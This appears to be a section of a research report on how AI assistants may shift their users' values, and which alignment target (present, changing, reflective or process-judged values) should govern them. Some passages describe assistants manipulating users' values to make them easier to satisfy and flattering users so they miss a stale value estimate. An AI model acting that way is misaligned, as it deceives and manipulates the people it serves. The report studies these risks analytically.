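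Approval after the event is an even less reliable guide. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may steer people towards a choice if they would, on reflection, judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, objects that steering someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting could pass this test just because he came to love the child. Final reward has the same flaw, because it also judges a change by the preferences that the change produced.

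Pettigrew argues that asking people both before and after fails too. A case in his book shows how awkward such tests can be. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and she would regret either choice. If she wrote it, her literary standards would rise and the novel would not meet them, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she didn't, she would keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, so she would wish she had written it.

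According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew eventually proposes a test in which people still judge a change before and after it happens, but can give weight to the values they hold at other times. The columnist would approve of adoption in advance if she gave her present values a weight of 0.6, and refuse at 0.8. An assistant applying this test would need to know her weights, and might be able to influence them too.

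### Limits on influence

Some later work tries to limit how an assistant changes people instead of looking for the right set of values to maximise. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a workshop paper, argues that ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often to be useful, and that any system people use regularly will influence them. It divides preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. It represents beliefs separately from preferences, so in its model the grain lender's discovery about her cousin's debt would not have to count as a change in what she wants.

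The system would try to improve the person's well-being over time, as well as it can estimate that, within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it may not create too much conflict between the layers, such as between wanting to scroll and wanting to finish a book.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret the outcome too much at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences may move only so far, and only so fast, from where they would have been under a comparison policy.
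- **Epistemic integrity:** it may not make the person's factual errors worse.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep options open.

If the columnist adopted the assistant, she would satisfy reflective endorsement, because at the end she would judge by her new values. Any protection would therefore have to come mostly from the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a comparison policy, and they cap both the total over time and the change at each step. They don't specify how large the caps should be or which comparison policy to use, though they suggest a human tutor for an educational system. If the columnist's alternative were an editor who also cared about readership, the assistant could change her a great deal and stay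 within the limit.

Their measure of influence also has a gap, because they compare expected preferences, which are averages over everything that might happen. Suppose an assistant was equally likely to raise or lower a person's ambition by the same large amount. Her expected ambition would be the same as without the assistant, so the assistant would pass, although it was certain to change her. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would close this gap.

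*Constructive Alignment* contains no theorem and no experiment. Kanwal and Tran call it a sketch and leave the main quantities, including how to measure each layer, for later work. The paper's most useful addition to the earlier model may be that it distinguishes what an AI system does from how its designers present it. A company could alter a model's influence without changing the model, for instance by showing suggestions only when the writer asks for them.

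The same loop could operate across a whole society. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term *performative target shift* for the possibility that an AI system's actions change the values by which people later judge it. The name comes from *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse makes customers withdraw their money. In Großmann's example, regular contact with AI systems may make people more accepting of ones that act on their own.

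Performative target shift differs from ordinary social change, in which values move for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose 60% of users approve of an assistant's moral advice this year and 70% approve next year, though the assistant has not changed. The assistant may have moved users' values towards its advice, their values may have changed for some other reason, or the people who disliked the advice may have left. Großmann argues that the shift is possible, but does not prove that it happens or measure it. To distinguish the shift from ordinary social change and measure it, researchers would need an estimate of how values would have developed without AI, like the one Yakura and colleagues made for words in podcasts.

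### Nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a testing ground from history. They wanted AI systems to learn how moral views have changed, so that the systems would not entrench today's mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, including books, newspapers and legal documents. To represent people of the past, they further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 for each of the nine centuries, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, which produced 18 models.

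To compare the models' values, the researchers used 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world, and condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers. They then set three tasks for methods of training an AI system, with each century as one step:

- **Follow:** keep the system's values close to those of the current century's stand-in.
- **Predict:** bring them close to those of later centuries as well.
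- **Coevolve:** let the system influence the stand-in, by training the stand-in on the system's output, and see how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

Only the third task includes an influence loop. In the first two, history continues in the same way whatever the system does.

Qiu and colleagues compared retraining the system on each century's preferences as they arrive with training it on a forecast that extends past trends. For example, if approval of a practice had fallen from 80% to 60% over one century, a straight-line forecast for the next century would be 40%.

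Forecasting had no consistent advantage over retraining. In the prediction task, forecasting scored up to 29.5 with RLHF, while retraining scored at most 23.3. With a newer method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, retraining scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. In the task with the influence loop, the best scores were 39.0 for forecasting and 38.6 for retraining, but both attempts to combine forecasting with RLHF failed because the training left the system unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

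The stand-ins are also weak evidence about people of the past. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on any from the thirteenth century, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree. Almost all the documents are in English, and for most of the period only a minority could write, so the models may reflect that minority's views. The scoring also counts movement towards the values of later centuries as progress, whatever those values were.

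Another limitation of the influence loop is that how far the stand-in moves depends on how much of the system's output the researchers train it on, and nobody has set that amount by studying real people. Velez and Nikolovski's trial suggests that a realistic amount for politics might be very low. Nobody has yet run a trial that could supply the amount for values.

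## Should an alignment target anticipate the changes its tools cause?

We can use formal models to work out what an assistant would do if it served a given version of a person's values, but not to decide which version it ought to serve. Writers on alignment have proposed four main answers: the values people hold now, their values as they change, the values they would hold on reflection, or no particular values, provided that any change comes about in an acceptable way. These answers lead to different views of what to do when a developer can foresee that an assistant will change its users.

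### Serving present values

The case for present values starts with consent. The columnist who is deciding whether to adopt a writing assistant can say what she wants, whereas the woman she might become can't yet object to anything. If the assistant keeps serving her present aims, it usually has nothing to gain by talking her into caring more about readership. (The formal models include exceptions.)

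Serving a person's present values can mean serving what she would want if she were better informed, rather than what she wants at the moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes this refinement. Such an assistant would remind the grain lender of the three sacks her cousin owes, because she already wants loans repaid. But the refinement covers only changes that come from learning or thinking harder. If the lender comes to value exactness for its own sake, she may be no better informed than before, and a rule about information can't settle whether to serve her old outlook or her new one.

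The main risk is that an assistant holds people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* contains a simple model of this. Each person's assistant keeps an estimate of that person's values. At every step, experience moves the person a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that best suit current conditions, and the assistant pulls the person a fraction *α* of the way back towards its estimate. The assistant also moves its estimate a fraction *λ* of the way towards the person's latest values. If conditions change at a steady rate, the person's values end up (*α* + *λ*) ÷ (*λw*) steps behind conditions. With the paper's default settings (0.1 for *α* and *λ*, 0.05 for *w*), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant never updated its estimate, the lag would keep growing.

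People in the model don't abandon an outdated assistant, because they judge it by how well it agrees with them, and their own values are out of date too. But the model's settings are invented, and by assumption, one set of values always suits current conditions best, so any distance from it counts as a loss. In a society that was becoming crueller, an assistant that slowed people's adaptation might do them good. The paper acknowledges that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

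### Following values as they change

The philosopher L. A. Paul has given the best-known reason to doubt that present values should always decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences or goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first part with durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can know from descriptions. Paul's standard example of an experience that does both is becoming a parent. Education may be another, and universities often promise in mission statements to transform their students.

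If Paul is right, a woman who cannot read doesn't fully know what she would be turning down if she refused to learn, so her refusal may deserve less weight than it seems to. Several philosophers reply that people can foresee more than Paul allows. Someone who helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent, and people with a good imagination can extend what they already know. Even if these replies fail, Paul's argument doesn't show that the later values are better. A man may be unable to imagine life as a compulsive gambler, but that is no reason to defer to the gambler he would become.

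In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) explains how a person can be responsible for acquiring a new value. The philosopher Galen Strawson's work suggests a dilemma. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already cared about, like someone who joins a gym because she values health. If it doesn't, it seems to have just happened to her. Callard's answer is *aspiration*. Suppose a woman suspects there is something in poetry she can't yet appreciate. She keeps reading, guided by her partial grasp of the person she is trying to become. Parents and teachers can help her, but they can't do the work for her. An assistant could therefore help by discussing a difficult poem with her, but not by writing her essay about it.

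An assistant that simply follows its user's latest values has no such limit. Carroll and colleagues showed that such an assistant could score well by making the user's values easier to satisfy. It would also respect changes in values that people make because they have no alternative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. For example, a woman whose family never let her go to school may sincerely say she doesn't want to read.

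It is also hard to tell when someone's values have changed. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes an employee who values honesty but follows an order to withhold information from a client during negotiations. An assistant that updated too quickly might conclude that she had stopped caring about honesty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that how developers should respond depends on why a person's moral judgments differ from one occasion to the next. They should give later answers more weight if the person has thought harder, but they need training methods that tolerate noise if the answers vary at random.

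### What people would want on reflection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a target for a future superintelligence that would not depend on people's values at any one date. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky extends this to morality, arguing that people once considered slavery normal and that people today probably accept something later generations will consider a crime. He therefore wants the system to work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

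The system would act only where these imagined wishes largely agree, and leave questions open where it could not predict them. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and their imagined wiser self *distance*. When the distance is short, Fred would readily agree with his wiser self's conclusion once someone explained it, but when it is long, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky suggests that distant selves should find it easier to stop an action than to demand one, although later in the essay he treats this rule as provisional. He also warns people against using the method on their friends. He thinks they should do only what a friend would readily agree to, because people predict badly and like to meddle.

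The method does not specify which tools the imagined people think with. Suppose a system simulates the grain lender spending ten years thinking about fair shares. In one simulation she works through cases in her ledger, and in another she argues aloud with her neighbours without writing anything down. She learns the same facts in both. If tools can change values, she might end up favouring proportional shares in the first and equal shares in the second. Whoever chose her tools would then have partly chosen what she wants "on reflection".

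Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different stable answers, and suggests that the imagined people could exclude influences they consider worthless, such as the most appealing trashy television. But they would already be thinking with some tool when they decided what to exclude. It would be safer to run the simulation with many tools and act only on what every version agreed on, though this might leave little agreement about merit and equality. How much the choice of tool matters is unknown, since no study has shown that a ledger changes values in this way.

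### Judging how the change happened

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, and *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays by Nora Ammann, start from the premise that values can change in both acceptable and unacceptable ways. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. "Legitimate" describes the process by which values change, just as an election can be legitimate whoever wins.

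Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches whatever videos a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed. Ammann proposes two criteria: how far the person directs the process, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change meets both criteria and Elsa's fails them. Finley's falls in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system may have weakened their ability to stop. Ammann considers these criteria a starting point, not a full account.

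Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar position from a different direction. They argue that preferences are a poor target because they come from deeper values and social norms, and that a general assistant should instead meet society's standards for a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant would:

- admit uncertainty about what the person wants
- help with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best
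- respect the person's values and let them develop, without manipulating or restricting them
- respect other people, and refuse to harm them directly

The third standard allows values to develop through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice "or even drift", so a change nobody chose would not automatically be a failure. Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence also concern the process. They point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose, as when schools teach tolerance and health services discourage smoking. They conclude that the aim is to make preference change visible and open to scrutiny rather than eliminate it.

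Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss a way to remove a system's motive for changing people. A system that adds up its rewards across different instructions may persuade its user to give easier ones. Developers could prevent this by building a system that has preferences only between possible futures that contain the same instructions at the same times. If the same idea worked for values, an assistant would have no reason to make the columnist care about readership. It could still change her as a side effect, as a ledger might. How to build such a system at scale is unclear.

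Drift is difficult for Ammann's criteria because it can happen without pressure. The columnist can reject any suggestion or stop using the assistant, but that freedom is of little use if she doesn't notice that her aims are changing. She would need somebody to measure the change and tell her. The criteria also aren't neutral between ways of life, since many communities value loyalty to tradition above choosing for oneself. If Goody and Watt were right that writing encouraged individualism, people may accept these criteria partly because they grew up among readers.

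### When a forecast helps to cause the change

Suppose an assistant predicts that in ten years a young doctor will care more about her career and less about living near her parents, so it suggests distant jobs more often. She takes one and makes friends there, and her work becomes the centre of her life. The forecast comes true, partly because the assistant acted on it. Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty in his own proposal, in which a system would look ahead to what people will value. The system's actions would be among the main forces shaping that future, and he had not worked out how to avoid an infinite regress.

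The equations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* can show how large the effect might be, although the paper does not discuss this case. Suppose conditions are constant, so experience alone would leave a person's values unchanged. Suppose also that the assistant pulls the person towards a forecast that always stays a distance *f* ahead of their current values, instead of towards its estimate of their past values. The person's values move until the assistant's pull, *αf*, equals the opposing pull of experience, which is *w* times the distance moved. That happens at a distance of *αf* ÷ *w*, or 2*f* with the default settings. Until then, each change the assistant causes seems to confirm the forecast.

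The danger comes from serving predicted values before anyone holds them. A developer could instead use the forecast to protect the doctor's choice, for example by making sure the assistant keeps mentioning jobs near her parents as often as it did at first. The developer would only have to predict where her values are likely to drift, not decide which of them are better. Warning her would also respect her judgment but may not be enough, since warnings did not help in the experiments on slanted writing assistants.

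### Who may decide

Each of these policies requires someone to decide which changes to allow. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) define value alignment as an ongoing process that must balance different groups' conflicting demands. Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI systems should reason about values over the long term, but leave open whose values should count and who should decide.

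One proposal is to let the people affected agree on the rules. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) defends principles that people with different values could all endorse after a fair deliberation. Nobody can deliberate fully about every reply, so an AI system would use approximations that take less effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also prefer agreement to adding up everybody's preferences. They fear that trying to build one system to serve humanity's combined preferences would concentrate power and end in a "tyranny of creator values". Fair procedures also need not count every preference equally. In their example, copyright holders could veto stories that an AI system copied from their work, even if most people might enjoy them.

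Großmann finds fair procedures more plausible than a search for one correct set of values, but objects that they move the problem to defining fairness. Value drift also makes the timing of deliberation a problem. If people deliberate after they have adopted an assistant, it may already have changed what they consider fair, but if they deliberate beforehand, they have to judge a way of life that none of them has tried. Deliberating once before adoption and again some years later would at least show which opinions had changed, though someone would still have to decide which verdict to follow.

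### Mass literacy in 1500

The test below applies these positions to a change that has already happened. This report devised the test, and its closest precedent is Yudkowsky's question of whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led to that.

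The council of a German town in 1500 asks a talking assistant whether to teach every child to read. Few of the townspeople can read, and they care above all about salvation and loyalty to the Church. Suppose that reading will eventually lead many of their descendants to leave the Church. (The schooling studies make this conceivable, but they did not isolate the effect of reading.)

An assistant that served the townspeople's present values would recommend the schools if it did not foresee this result, because reading helps people pray and keep accounts. If it did foresee the result, it would have to advise against the schools or recommend that they teach only approved texts, so better forecasting would make it more opposed to literacy.

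If the assistant followed values as they changed, it would have no such objection. The councillors want the schools now, and their descendants would be content with the values they had acquired. But if a prince used the schools to teach obedience to himself, the assistant would serve that value too once the lessons had worked. Callard's account would support lessons for a weaver who suspected there was something in books for her. It gives less support for teaching a six-year-old whose parents send her to school, because she may not be aspiring to anything.

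An assistant that asked what the townspeople would want on reflection would probably favour literacy, mainly because the question is about what a townsman would want if he "knew more". He would then know much of what is in books, so he would be very like a reader. If the assistant instead imagined him learning from sermons and public debate, he might conclude that it is better to hear scripture in company than to read it alone. The councillors might not understand either conclusion. In that case, under Yudkowsky's provisional rule about distance, the assistant might allow the schools but not press for them.

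If it judged by process, the assistant would ask how the schools worked. It would support lessons that adults could take up and leave as they pleased, and it would tell the council that reading might weaken the Church. It would object to schools like the Liberian one where a child was beaten for checking how many legs an insect has. This approach is harder to apply to children. A rule that learners must direct their own change would have forbidden the compulsory schooling that governments later introduced, but if parents may decide for their children, the rule permits a great deal of indoctrination. A reasonable compromise would be to ask whether the lessons leave children better able to question them later. Learning to read does this if children can get books that disagree with their teachers.

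It would be a mistake to judge the positions simply by whether they approve of literacy, because everyone who could judge them today grew up in a literate society and may value reading partly for that reason. Without relying on hindsight, though, we can say that an assistant that served present values would support the schools only because it could not see where they would lead. A developer who adopted this target and wanted people to remain free to change would therefore have a reason not to forecast drift at all.

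### How AI differs from earlier tools

Unlike an alphabet, an AI assistant can give advice and adapt it to one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a study in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information about the people it was trying to persuade, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. In another cited study, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Both studies measured deliberate persuasion, which had little effect in Velez and Nikolovski's longer trial. Still, there is more reason to watch for drift in users' values with an assistant that can adapt to them than with a ledger.

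Individual replies also make it harder to forecast what will happen to any one user. The philosopher Sarah Moss's argument about transformative experience, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one cannot take 50% as her own chance. Likewise, if a third of an assistant's users became more ambitious, the columnist could not assume that her own chance was one in three, because writers, or people who argue with the assistant, might respond differently.

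An assistant can also flatter its user, which makes it harder for her to notice that its estimate of her values is out of date. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a user is less likely to use an assistant as the gap between its estimate and her values grows. With a gap of 0.5 and the default settings, she uses it 29% of the time. If flattery hides 80% of the penalty for that gap, she uses it 78% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that continued use of an assistant is weak evidence that it still serves its users.

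A company can build its own aims into an assistant, much as the Chinese government did with textbooks, so a state school curriculum is a closer comparison than the alphabet. This possibility strengthens the case for watching how users change, because a shift that looks accidental may benefit somebody. It also makes long-range forecasts less reliable, because outsiders rarely know a company's plans and a new owner can change them.

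The small number of suppliers matters for a similar reason. Any Vai man who knew the script could teach it to a friend, so no one controlled how people used it. But a slant in a widely used model reaches all its users at once. That makes drift more worrying but also easier to study, since researchers have only a few systems to test.

Developers can correct a slant in an assistant's next version even after people have come to depend on it, whereas a town that regretted teaching its children to read could not take the skill back. Being able to revise an assistant makes long forecasts less reliable, because a five-year study may describe a model that nobody uses any more. It also makes them less necessary, because developers could measure drift in users' values as it happens and respond. They would still need a baseline recorded before those values had moved.

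The rapid spread of AI assistants strengthens the case for anticipating drift but also makes drift harder to forecast. Reading took thousands of years to reach most people, whereas AI assistants reached hundreds of millions within a few years, which left schools, laws and customs little time to adjust. If Inglehart is right that people form their values mainly before adulthood, studies of today's adults could miss most of the effect. That part would appear only when children raised with AI assistants grew up, and by then developers would have replaced those assistants many times.
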